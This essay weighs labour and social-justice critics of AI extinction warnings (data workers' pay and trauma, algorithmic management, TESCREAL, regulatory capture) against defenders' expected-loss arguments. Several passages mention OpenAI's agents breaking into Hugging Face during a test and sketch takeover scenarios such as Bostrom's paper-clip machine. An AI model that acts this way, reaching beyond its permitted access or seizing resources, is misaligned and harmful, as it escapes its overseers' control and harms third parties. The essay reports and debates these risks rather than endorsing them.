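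In February 2026 a Swedish newspaper revealed that Meta's camera glasses were capturing intimate footage. Grace said that Meta's tasks stopped arriving on the night the story came out, and that managers started looking for whoever had leaked the information. On 16 April Sama announced that it was making Grace and more than 1,000 colleagues redundant because Meta was ending its engagement in Nairobi. Neither company answered Arends' request for comment, and Meta may have had other reasons to leave. But data workers often see a system's failures before anyone else. If they expect to lose their jobs when a failure becomes public, people who worry about dangerous AI will lose a source of early warnings.

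The workers have organised despite this. The moderators formed a union in 2023, as Richard Mathenge recounts on film (in *Data Workers Organizing*). By late 2025 the Data Labelers Association had 800 members and was asking platforms to accept a code of conduct, with employment contracts, fair pay, breaks and psychological support. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), a study of Africa's content moderation industry conducted with its workers, interprets their demands as a struggle for recognition as professionals. According to a Radio France Internationale report (allAfrica, *Kenya*, 2026), the dispute reached France in September 2026, when the French union CGT and two Kenyan groups served formal notice on Teleperformance, which now owns Majorel, over its Kenyan subsidiary's treatment of staff.

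### Pay and health in the field studies

Equidem, a labour-rights organisation, conducted the widest set of interviews. For *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), its investigators spoke to 113 data labellers and content moderators in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines, and reported post-traumatic stress, dependence on drugs or alcohol, exploitative contracts and union-busting. According to Equidem's *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*, the interviews took place between August and October 2024, and 42 of the interviewees worked for Meta's subcontractors.

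Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* cites a more precise figure from Equidem, that 76 workers in Colombia, Ghana and Kenya reported 60 incidents of psychological harm, including anxiety, depression and panic attacks. One person can report several incidents, so the number of workers harmed may be fewer than 60. People who have been harmed may also be more willing to be interviewed. The figure is good evidence that the harm happens and is not extremely rare, but it can't be used to estimate the share of all data workers affected.

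Fairwork, a research project in Oxford and Berlin that scores platforms on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation, surveyed more than 700 platform workers. According to Brookings' summary, none of the 15 platforms it assessed did better than the "bare minimum". Fairwork also found that crowdworkers in the Global South had substantially worse conditions than those in the North, even when they did the same tasks for the same client and did them at least as well. This comparison is more useful to the critics than further testimony because it makes it hard to blame low pay on low skill.

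American data workers are better off than Grace, though many are still poor. AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 of them between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 at length. The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, and 22 per cent said they had been homeless at some point because they could not afford housing. Only 23 per cent had health insurance from their employer, and 62 per cent said their employer offered no mental health support. Women made up 52 per cent of those who gave their gender, so data work was not overwhelmingly female in this sample.

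A union and an advocacy group ran the survey and recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted people with complaints. Still, many respondents liked working from home at hours that fit around an illness, a disability or a child, and wanted to stay if the pay improved. One woman in Pennsylvania checked online content while her daughter played and napped, because she could not afford childcare.

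The companies dispute much of this. Scale AI told Rojas that it warns workers about disturbing topics in advance, lets them stop at any time, offers a support hotline and pays at least the local minimum wage. Anthropic said it requires its subcontractors to pay labellers at least $16 an hour, and OpenAI pointed to its rules on fair pay and safety. Appen told Silva that new rates now bring every contributor up to at least the local minimum wage. Scale AI called Fairwork's scoring "overly subjective in key areas".

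Some of these replies can be true without answering the complaint. A Telus worker in the American study had seen videos of people dying and of animals being tortured, and said that anyone who opted out might find no other tasks available. A right to refuse is of little use if refusing leaves a worker with nothing to do. Other disagreements are about facts. Kenyan labellers say that Remotasks cut off their access in March 2024 and kept money it owed them. Its parent company says it closed accounts for breaches of the rules and paid for every completed task. Settling this would require the payment records, which outsiders do not have.

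Scale AI has also commissioned research from Oxford Economics, which describes annotators as a "key enabler of AI growth". The National's *An Oxford Economics report says that AI data annotators* (2025) quotes this description and notes that Scale AI paid for the research. The article also reports that Scale AI has settled lawsuits over underpayment and misclassification in California, and that the US Department of Labor dropped an investigation into the company. These outcomes are weak evidence for either side, because a company can settle without admitting fault and an investigation can be dropped without clearing the company.

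### When software sets the pay

Many people who don't help make AI also work under algorithmic management. A 2025 OECD survey of 6,047 managers in six countries found that 90 per cent of those in the United States worked in firms that used at least one algorithmic management tool, compared with an average of 79 per cent in the European countries (Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights*). Even a program that draws up the weekly rota counts as such a tool. Online platforms tend to go further. Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* describes how they combine client ratings with response times, keystrokes and screen activity, and restrict low scorers' access to better-paid jobs or automatically deactivate their accounts.

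A Telus worker who checks material for Google gave the American researchers an example of how this affects pay. Each task comes with an "average estimated time". The worker may have five minutes to decide whether a three-hour YouTube video breaks the rules. If the check takes ten minutes, the worker said, Telus pays for five.

Suppose a rater earns $14 an hour, the rate two other Telus workers reported, and a proper check takes ten minutes. She checks six videos in an hour, but the software credits her with only five minutes for each, so she earns $7. That is about half the minimum wage at the time in Missouri, where one of those workers lived, which was $13.75. If she cuts every check to five minutes, she gets through twelve videos and earns the full $14. Because of the time estimate, a careful rater earns less than a careless one, even if no manager decides to underpay her or tells her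 to skim.

The Telus worker was partly guessing at the rule ("I think what is going on is ..."), and interviews are weaker evidence of pay than payroll records. But the survey suggests the pressure is common. Of the 69 per cent of respondents who had to meet estimated times, more than half said the times were often too short to do the task accurately. Unpaid waiting reduces earnings too. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30 per cent received any pay for it. Someone on the median wage and hours who also waited eight unpaid hours a week would effectively earn $11.76 an hour. A minimum hourly rate like Anthropic's protects workers from these losses only if it covers waiting and overruns.

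The software can also cut workers off from work altogether. Nearly a third of respondents had been suspended, almost always without pay. One former Outlier worker was locked out for three months after a notice about "community guidelines" and got back in only because a manager intervened. This suggested to the worker that an automated system had raised the flag and no person had looked at it.

The workers thought hurried checking made AI less safe, and they might be right. In late 2024 Google told raters to stop skipping specialised answers they could not judge, and to rate the parts they understood. One rater caught a model's erroneous claim that ginkgo could control tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder. Nobody in the study counted how many such errors got through, so it does not show that models are worse as a result. Anyone who relies on human raters still has good reason to ask how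 much time they had.

### Hanna and Bender against the extinction statement

In a 2024 Scientific American article, Alex Hanna, research director at Gebru's institute, and Emily M. Bender used algorithmic management as an argument against talk of extinction. They wrote that such software subjects workers to "run-of-the-mill wage theft" and is spreading. Executives had meanwhile signed the Statement on AI Risk and made what Hanna and Bender called toothless promises to the White House. They also accused corporate laboratories of publishing junk science that draws regulators towards imaginary scenarios, and wanted policymakers to turn to research on what automated systems already do to people.

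Hanna and Bender also complained that the people whose labels keep a chatbot from producing its most toxic output do repetitive and often traumatic work, while global competition drives down their pay. They objected, too, that employers lay off people with stable jobs, then hire them back for less to correct what the machine produces. They did not examine a case of wage theft, but the rater with the five-minute limit fits their description. Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer for Accenture on Google projects, partly fits it too. She told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that her team seemed to spend a quarter of the day answering complaints about errors. The client wanted the writers to prove that its AI tool had introduced the errors.

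However, wage theft alone does not show that worrying about extinction is a distraction, just as unpaid overtime at a chemical plant is not evidence of whether the tanks are about to burst. Hanna and Bender also need to show that extinction is a fantasy, and they argue for this separately. They compare language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, toys that give random answers to questions, and say that the models do not understand what their text means, let alone reason.

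The article's dismissal of machines "going rogue" as a subject for regulators is much harder to defend now that OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face, whether or not they understood what they were doing. The attack was still a long way from human extinction. The article's complaints about labour have held up better, and a reader could accept them while rejecting everything Hanna and Bender say about language models.

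### Contracts, courts and a new convention

Labour critics are right that legal remedies exist, but workers have found them hard to use. Rojas notes that Kenya has no law on data annotation. Leila Chaibi, a left-wing member of the European Parliament, told Rojas that click workers do not appear in the EU's AI rules or in the directive on platform work, which Chaibi had helped to pass.

Bargaining has sometimes worked. In 2024 Accenture staff who work on Google Help won a contract that bans keystroke and mouse monitoring and guarantees 30 days' notice of layoffs. But a contractor's biggest client can undo such gains. Data workers at Appen who trained Google's models won a pay rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour in 2023. A year later Google, which supplied about 30 per cent of Appen's revenue, ended the contract. Google said it wanted to be more efficient, and the timing does not prove that the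 pay rise was the reason. In September 2025 almost 250 people lost their jobs at GlobalLogic, another Google contractor, after several of them complained about pay and conditions. Google told Rojas that GlobalLogic, as the employer, was responsible. Cases like these are why AWU-CWA and TechEquity want technology companies to share legal liability with their subcontractors.

The most ambitious remedy proposed so far is a binding international treaty on platform work. A coalition of seven African labour organisations, including the Data Labelers Association, demanded one as delegates met in Geneva in June 2026. HapaKenya's *Kenyan gig workers demand Global protections at Geneva ILO Summit* (2026) lists demands for employee status, safeguards against unexplained deactivation, and extra pay when companies use workers' data to train AI. The coalition also wanted disputes heard where the work is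 done, so that a Kenyan worker would not have to pursue a grievance in the Netherlands.

On 12 June the International Labour Conference adopted Convention No. 193 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. The convention covers pay, health, social security, algorithmic management and the correct classification of workers (Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026)), and it extends to data work on platforms (Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* (2026)). It will bind only the countries that ratify it. Bot Populi reports that the US government voted against adoption and that the Indian and UK governments abstained. The treaty may therefore do least in some of the places where data workers most need it. Twenty of the 30 contractors on Silva's list have their headquarters in the United States, and women in India now film their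 housework to train robots.

### What organised labour says about the risk debate

Within days of the Pause letter, Gebru, Bender and their co-authors had published a DAIR statement asking that gig workers and moderators be given a say. It argued that accountability "properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders". They wanted laws that would make companies document their training data and answer for what their products do. They also argued that companies had chosen to race towards ever larger models for profit, and that society did not have to adapt to that race. On this view, talk of powerful digital minds makes it easier to forget that a company chose the contractor and set the price.

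Unions joined the argument in autumn 2023. On 30 October, two days before the British government opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), Britain's main union federation, organised it with the campaign groups Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. Signatories included the AFL-CIO, the TUC's American counterpart, and the European and international union confederations. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) quotes the letter at length.

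The signatories called the summit a closed-door event, "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of systems whose makers now wanted to shape the rules. They said that the workers and communities most affected by AI had been pushed to the margins, and their first example of a present harm was "being fired from your job by algorithm". Kate Bell of the TUC complained that working people had yet to be included in the discussions. The letter's argument is partly the distraction claim, for which it offers no measurement. The complaint about who was included is easier to check and does not depend on whether extinction is likely. The signatories also wrote that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks", so they did not dismiss future dangers.

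By 2026 American union leaders were also describing AI in catastrophic terms. National Press Club's *AFL-CIO's Shuler says AI will be labor's next big battleground* reports a speech in which Liz Shuler, the president of the AFL-CIO, called unregulated AI "the single biggest threat to working people of our lifetime". She also called it "a right now issue". As an example, she said that a worker who felt ill had died after an AI system told them to keep working or risk losing the job, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'*.

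Lorena Gonzalez, who leads California's union federation, went further in an AFL-CIO press release, describing unregulated AI as "an existential threat to workers, the public and humanity". Another AFL-CIO release, about a press conference in Sacramento, refers to the "existential risks that AI poses to workers", but the threats it lists are to jobs, rights and freedoms. Unions' use of the word "existential" does not show that they now worry about extinction.

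Unions also have competing interests. Shuler and the heads of the car workers' and teachers' unions appeared with Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants a moratorium on building data centres (Sanders's Senate office, *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*). But Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) reports that unions at the AFL-CIO's June convention saw opportunities for their members to build data centres, while also calling for significant regulation of AI.

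Some of the old opponents signed the same letter to Congress in the spring of 2026. In the letter, reproduced in the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), the AFL-CIO, the National Domestic Workers Alliance and others ask for federal AI laws that put workers first and leave states free to go further. By 7 May the Future of Life Institute, which had published the Pause letter three years earlier, had also signed. One signature shows little about how the institute divides its money or its staff's time, but it counts against the idea that people who fear catastrophe will not support workers' demands.

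The letter is about employers who use AI on their own workers. It does not mention people who label data or rate answers, although the Communications Workers of America, AWU-CWA's parent union, also signed it.

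## The argument that talk of extinction serves companies and the privileged

A common suspicion is that the Future of Life Institute helps the wrong people whenever it warns about extinction, even if it also signs a letter with the AFL-CIO. Critics who share this suspicion make four claims, often in the same interview. They say that comfortable people notice a danger only once it could reach them, and that company leaders talk about a future disaster to avoid answering for damage they could repair now. They also say that the fear of superintelligence comes from an ideology with an ugly history, and that the warnings bring AI companies investment and favourable rules.

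Any of these claims could be true while the others are false. A chief executive might be sincere, hold no unusual beliefs about the future, and still profit from favourable rules. A professor who owns no shares might overlook badly paid workers because she has never met any. None of the claims alone shows how likely extinction is.

### Selective alarm

Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, made the argument about privilege in an interview with Slate, which *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* quotes. She listed people whose lives AI systems already threaten or harm, among them low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people. She said that if a risk has to be existential before it is big enough to care about, everyone must wait for a danger that includes "the most privileged person in the entire world", and harms to people with less power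 don't matter until then. She acknowledged that nobody says this out loud, but said the structure of the argument implies it.

She is right about how extinction risk is defined. It has to threaten everyone, including the safest person alive. If new software halved the income of every home aide in the world but left other people's incomes unchanged, millions of families would suffer, but it would not count as an existential risk.

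Gebru told Duran (2026), in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, that in 2015 she asked Elon Musk why he worried so much about AI, and whether climate change wasn't the existential risk. Musk answered that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could. Gebru thinks billionaires reason like this because they are so privileged that they "can't think of anything else in the world attacking them". This reasoning reminded her of their worries about bunkers and about how to pay the guards once money is worthless.

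This may well be right about how some rich men choose their fears. But a danger that reaches the most privileged people also reaches everyone else, probably sooner, because others have less protection. People who warn about extinction also want governments to act before anyone dies. Whittaker objects to waiting to address other harms, but that wait follows only if people think a harm must threaten extinction to deserve public concern.

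Musk's answer to Gebru came close to doing that, but the Statement on AI Risk did not. Its signatories placed extinction "alongside other societal-scale risks", as quoted in Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat*. Their examples were nuclear war and pandemics, and nearly everyone survives most pandemics. Whittaker could reply that money does not reliably protect people from either danger.

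Her suspicion is easier to check against individuals, by looking at what they did when other people complained. After Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak about its dangers, Whittaker told Fast Company that she was disappointed by his "redemption tour". She said he "didn't really show up" when Gebru, Mitchell and others took real risks, much earlier in their careers, to stop some of the companies' worst impulses. Hinton did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. The criticism is fair if her account is accurate, but Hinton could have failed his colleagues and still be right about extinction.

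Whittaker would rather people looked to unions. In *The Futurist Summit*, a transcript of a public discussion, she praised Hollywood writers for withholding their labour until they won limits on how studios use AI, and pointed to Uber and Lyft drivers contesting the software that manages them. She contrasted them with people "taking selfies with Elon Musk and calling it a regulatory agenda". The writers' success is a good reason to support unions, but unions would help less with an AI system that escaped from a laboratory, because workers could not stop it by striking.

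### Harms that the signatories could repair

Geographers of care study how caring, and responsibility for it, is spread across people and places. Starting from this approach, the geographer Jessica McLean argues in *Responsibility, care and repair in/of AI* (2024) that the extinction statement "crystallises techno-capitalists' lack of care and responsibility" for social and environmental harms that digital technologies already cause. In her view, its backers warn of a future threat when they should identify their own part in present problems. She wants care, repair and responsibility to come first, and draws on research that extends care beyond humans and treats digital life as having material effects.

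Many present harms, unlike extinction, can be repaired, often by a particular company. For example, the head of a laboratory that gets its labels through contractors could decide this month to pay raters for the hours they spend waiting. The signatories asked only that reducing the risk of extinction "should be a global priority", without saying who should do what. Their comparisons with pandemics and nuclear weapons also demanded little of AI companies, since nobody blames them for either. Climate change would have been a more awkward example for the companies, because data centres contribute to it.

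"Techno-capitalists" describes Altman reasonably well, but not the many academics who signed, most of whom have no contractors to instruct. McLean also expects a lot from a single sentence. When an executive says that his own product might kill everyone, he is in a way admitting responsibility. This could count against him in a negligence case, where a court usually asks whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm. Someone who predicted it on television will struggle to argue that he couldn't have.

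The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* calls this evasion an "accountability sink", the writer Dan Davies's term for anything that lets people pass the blame along until it disappears. It says superintelligent AI would be the ultimate example. Gebru, Bender and their co-authors had already insisted in 2023 that the builders are accountable. The attack on Hugging Face shows how much the wording matters. Saying that rogue agents escaped blames the software, while saying that OpenAI ran a test in which its systems broke into another company identifies whom the victim could sue.

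Lina Khan, in *Slippery slop*, prefers the second description. Khan chaired the Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer-protection agency, under President Biden. She writes that AI executives talk as if no laws applied to them, when laws on defective products, negligence and consumer protection already do. She wants state and federal enforcers to hold executives accountable immediately for the Hugging Face hack and similar breaches. Worry about dangerous systems therefore does not have to reduce accountability, since Khan treats it as a reason to enforce the law.

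*Beyond the robot apocalypse*, by Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, treats the problem as one of justice. The five authors, who work mostly in bioethics, complain that catastrophe "sells too well" and that biased algorithms, lost creative work and invaded privacy look trifling beside the end of humanity. They want a "just transition" to societies that depend on AI, by which they mean ensuring that people alive now can lead minimally good lives, challenging the power of the largest companies, and involving the communities that AI harms. They contrast an extractive economy, which takes data from people's bodies, art and movements, with a regenerative one that is accountable to those people.

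Part of this argument is a prediction about psychology. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* and did not confirm it. The moral part is stronger. Jecker and colleagues cite critics who say that effective altruism, the movement to do as much good as possible, puts impartiality and maximising wellbeing above the standpoint of oppressed people. They agree that future people count, but say that "ethics is about more than doing the math". A company that has poisoned a village owes the villagers clean water, even if its money would save more lives elsewhere, because it did the poisoning. A firm that gave its moderators post-traumatic stress seems to owe them treatment for the same reason.

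Jecker and colleagues mostly object to longtermism, though, and many of the warnings of 2026 do not depend on it. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Anyone who believed him would fear for people already alive, including the disadvantaged communities whose voices Jecker and colleagues want to raise. If his estimate is right, what a company owes its data workers as a matter of justice gives no one a reason to ignore that risk.

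### TESCREAL

Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres have a theory about where the fear comes from. In a 2024 paper they argued that a bundle of related ideologies drives the race to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning a system that could do most of what a human mind can do. They called the bundle TESCREAL, after its parts:

- Transhumanism holds that people should use technology to escape the limits of the human body and mind.
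- Extropianism is a Californian version of transhumanism from the late 1980s that celebrated limitless growth.
- Singularitarians expect machines to improve themselves so quickly that they transform the world, and want to bring this about safely.
- Cosmists hope that humans will merge with technology and spread through space.
- Rationalism, in this context, is an online movement around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose members try to correct errors in their own reasoning.
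- Effective altruism supplies the E and the A.
- Longtermism supplies the L.

The acronym began as a convenience, because listing each person's ties to different movements throughout a paper proved unmanageable. At the event recorded in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explained that the same people kept turning up in several movements. Nick Bostrom, for example, who imagined the paper-clip machine, helped found longtermism, and his institute at Oxford shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. He had also co-founded an international association of transhumanists in 1998. Gebru said she was primarily interested in eugenics, and in how it influenced both people's reasons for wanting AGI and their ideas of what AGI would do.

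The link between transhumanism and eugenics is real, at least in outline. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word transhumanism in the 1950s, later became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. There are also more recent links between people who warn about AI and people who build it. The Contrarian notes that Altman's Twitter biography once read "eliezer yudkowsky fan fiction account", although Yudkowsky now thinks that building superintelligence would kill everyone. Gebru told Duran that billionaires such as Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, have put money into AI for as long as they have called it an existential risk. She thinks the contradiction has a purpose. In the story she describes, AI will bring utopia if "the good guys" control it and the apocalypse if anyone else does.

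That is a good description of how a founder might justify starting another AI company, but as a reason to dismiss the danger, the thesis is guilt by association. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" and also worked out the statistics of correlation, and nobody has to give up correlation because of him. The bundle also groups people who want to build superintelligence with people who want to ban it. Prospect defends this grouping by saying that boosters and doomers both proclaim the technology's awesome power, but people can agree that a technology is powerful and disagree completely about whether to build it.

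Shared origins matter when someone cites the number of worried experts as evidence. Agreement among hundreds of people would count for a good deal if they had reached the same conclusion separately, but for much less if most of them had picked it up from the same few blogs and institutes, because they could all have repeated one mistake. Gebru and Torres give some reason to suspect that the people around Bostrom and Yudkowsky picked up their views this way. That is harder to suspect of Hinton, who spent decades building neural networks before he began to warn about them.

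The best argument in the 2024 paper, which doesn't depend on history, is that nobody can properly test whether a system meant to do anything is safe. Engineers can test a bridge or a translation program because they know what it is supposed to do, but a system meant to do anything has no such specification. Gebru and Torres therefore urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead. People who fear extinction often say something similar. David Krueger, who studies AI safety at the University of Montreal, wants governments to halt the growth of AI's computing power and complexity. "We just don't know how to build it safely," he says in Democracy Now!'s *Amid Growing Fears of Rogue AI* (2026). Krueger and Gebru disagree about what such a system could do, but both would rather nobody built it.

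### Superintelligence as male rivalry

Gebru told Duran that "it's usually all men" who write the open letters about existential risk. Prospect blames Silicon Valley for a myth of "super-smart men (it's always men)" whose inventions are beyond everyone else. These men, it says, imply that AI is so dangerous because it comes from their special genius.

A feminist reading applies the same suspicion to how the machine is portrayed. In the usual story, a superintelligence outwits its rivals, seizes their resources and ends up in charge, which is roughly what an ambitious founder hopes to do. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who is not a feminist theorist, made a similar complaint in 2015. He said that such stories project an alpha-male psychology on to intelligence, and that few technological prophets imagined an AI developing along female lines, good at solving problems but with no wish to dominate.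 On this argument, intelligence and ambition are different things, so anyone who describes an AI that lusts for power should explain where that desire came from.

Some of the facts are less tidy than the critics suggest. The letters of 2015 and 2023 that Gebru mentioned came from the Future of Life Institute, and two of its five founders, Victoria Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark, are women. (A paper on feminism and superintelligence that its authors sent to the journal Feminist Theory was a hoax, and is not evidence of what feminists think.)

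A motive for holding a belief does not show that the belief is false. A jealous husband, for example, may be right that his wife is unfaithful. The best-known argument that AI is dangerous also does not give the machine any masculine qualities. Bostrom's paper-clip machine has no rivals and no desire to win. It takes over because raw material and freedom from interference help it make paper clips, as they would help with almost any other goal. To answer that argument, a critic has to show that real systems would not behave this way, whatever the personalities of the people who find it convincing.

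Rivalry between men could still be part of the danger. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he said it and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". If Altman, Musk and Amodei cut corners because each hates to lose to the others, an accident becomes more likely. A feminist who thinks masculine competition shapes the industry would then have another reason to take the warnings seriously.

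### Company interest and regulatory capture

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of leading technology companies, including Musk, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, signed a voluntary set of AI safety standards at the White House. Two days later Gebru, a winner of that year's Right Livelihood Award, told Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, that the executives were marketing their products as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" instead of discussing "faulty, unreliable systems". She described the situation as "regulatory capture", saying the executives were also lobbying to police themselves so that nobody could hold them liable under existing laws.

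Bender had repeated her charge of distraction in May. According to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), she told the BBC that companies were saying "look over here" while environmental destruction and labour exploitation carried on. The claims about marketing and capture are separate because they concern what companies gain.

Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) has the clearest version of the marketing claim. It argues that when insiders say their product could end humanity, they mean that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Companies don't normally sell products this way. Airlines, for example, do not advertise how badly their planes could crash. Weapons are the exception, as The Contrarian points out, because buyers want them to be frightening. AI companies sell to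 both kinds of customer. The claim that AI could end the world may appeal to an investor or a defence ministry, but probably not to a hospital that wants help with patient records.

It is hard to say what would count against the marketing claim if it can explain both a company's decision to sell shares and its decision to delay the sale. Gebru told Duran that companies were "amping up this rhetoric" ahead of share sales and defence contracts, and then that they were using it as an excuse not to go public. Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* says many people suspect that the forecasts inflate the bubble before the shares go on sale. In The Contrarian, the suspicion is that a slowdown could give companies more time to raise profits before selling shares.

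Comparing companies is a better test of the marketing claim. The heads of Meta and Nvidia have as much to sell as Altman and Amodei, but they have mostly played down the risk of extinction and have not lacked money. The claim may fit some companies, but companies can clearly sell AI without warning of extinction.

Regulatory capture could begin with executives telling lawmakers that a technology is extremely powerful and that few people understand it. The lawmakers would then turn to those few for advice, and the advice would suit their companies. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied the Senate hearings on AI oversight held in 2023 and 2024 and found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Their presence does not prove that they got what they wanted. At the first hearing, Altman asked for an agency to license the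 most powerful models, but no such agency was created.

Khan's evidence is more recent. She writes that Amodei, while warning that his products could end humanity, proposed that the companies police themselves and that the government exempt them from antitrust law so they could agree to slow down together. Competition law normally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit production, because they tend to do so to raise prices. A joint slowdown might make AI safer and also spare the leading companies the cost of competing with each other, so the public could benefit and still have reason to be suspicious. In WBOI's *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (2026), Khan called the White House accord "laughably toothless", especially given the serious dangers the companies themselves describe.

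Zeteo sees another sign of capture in a bill that Anthropic drafted. The bill would let regulators block the release of a model that threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion of damage. Zeteo treats this as permission to hurt up to 50 people, which is unfair, since anyone a model injured could presumably still sue. But Anthropic did choose a threshold that excludes nearly everything that has happened to data workers, such as moderators developing post-traumatic stress.

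The capture argument has changed since 2023, when Lazar and his co-authors feared strict rules that only the largest companies could afford to follow. Gebru and Khan now describe lax arrangements that might replace enforcement. Companies can benefit from either, but critics who count both as capture should say which rules would satisfy them. Khan does so by proposing mandatory testing, independent supervision and breaking up the largest companies, none of which the executives are likely to have asked for.

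She also gives an example that weakens the link between capture and talk of extinction. From about 2018, she writes, Meta set up schemes to govern itself that seemed intended mainly to keep government scrutiny away, and juries later heard that it had concealed evidence of harm to children. Meta did this without any talk of extinction, so companies don't need that fear to achieve capture, though it may make capture easier.

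Some evidence also suggests that the capture is incomplete. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others over risks to consumers. Khan doubts that an administration whose president has private lunches with the executives will investigate them seriously.

### Warnings from people outside the companies

Many people who warn of extinction have nothing to sell, which is evidence that the warnings are not only a sales pitch. Krueger's moratorium would badly damage the companies' business. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for many years, and their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns against building it. The institute's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, said in Democracy Now!'s *Should U.N. Help Set Global AI Rules?* (2026)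 that there was "a bunch of reason to be cynical" about the heads of AI companies but that he thought their fears were sincere.

Others, such as Hinton and Coxon, gave up jobs in the industry. Coxon denied that researchers who predict extinction are part of a marketing stunt. Prospect found it odd that a "junior researcher" of 27 had set off such a panic. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent sceptic about current AI, rejects Coxon's forecast. But Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, said it was absurd for people to call Coxon an entry-level employee, because Coxon had spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI. Marcus thinks Coxon is in a position to testify about what people inside the two companies believe, and that evidence counts against a simple story of cynical executives inventing a threat.

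The critics' partial answer is that sincere people can be useful to companies. Paris Marx, in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, advises caution about industry insiders' accounts of where the technology is going. An insider may be honest about a belief that everyone in the office shares. Bender objects to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", in which journalists readily believe insiders and label critics as sceptics. When Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter answered, "Wow. Oh my god", rather than asking how anyone could arrive at such a number.

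According to The Contrarian, think-tanks linked to effective altruism, including Bourgon's institute, have received many millions of dollars from Silicon Valley. That is a good reason to check whether their proposals favour donors, but a ban on the donors' most ambitious product would be hard to explain as a favour to them.

Bernie Sanders does not fit the theory either. He fears extinction, but he has no AI company to promote and he campaigns with union leaders. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reports that when he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced their bill for a data-centre moratorium, he talked about extinction at length and she did not. His adviser Faiz Shakir thinks the established AI safety groups that made this fear respectable are too close to the companies, and has accused them of "coziness around AI development".

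## How defenders of the AI risk debate reply

Defenders of the AI risk debate can agree that companies treat data workers badly, and even that some executives profit from frightening people, and still see no reason to talk less about catastrophe. They usually argue that a catastrophe would be far worse than anything AI does now.

### The size of the loss

An expected loss is a loss multiplied by its probability. If AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, the expected loss is 80 million deaths. In this example either everyone dies or nobody does, but the figure is useful for comparing a gamble with a certainty. A government that cared only about the average number of deaths would consider a 1 per cent chance of extinction as bad as the certain death of 80 million people. The calculation does not depend on longtermism, because it includes only people who are already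 alive. A longtermist would add everybody who might have been born later and get a much larger number.

Many people who worry about AI would call 1 per cent too low. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Hinton has estimated the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, and that Musk has put it as high as 20. A survey of thousands of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, cited in Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, found a median answer between 5 and 10 per cent, depending on the question's wording, and an average between 15 and 20. The survey also covered outcomes about as bad as extinction, so its figures can't be used directly in the calculation. Fortune (2026) reports that Hubinger, whose own estimate is above 10 per cent within a decade, said Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, or getting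 it to pursue the goals people intend.

Some defenders regard extinction as the likely outcome, not a small chance. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) set out the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that nothing will stop AI at the human level. In the board game Go, for example, AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. They think a system more capable than any human would very probably pursue goals of its own, and that with present methods these would very probably be the wrong goals. They therefore expect extinction if researchers build such a system with anything like today's understanding. Anyone who accepts this argument doesn't need the 1 per cent calculation, which is meant for people who are not convinced.

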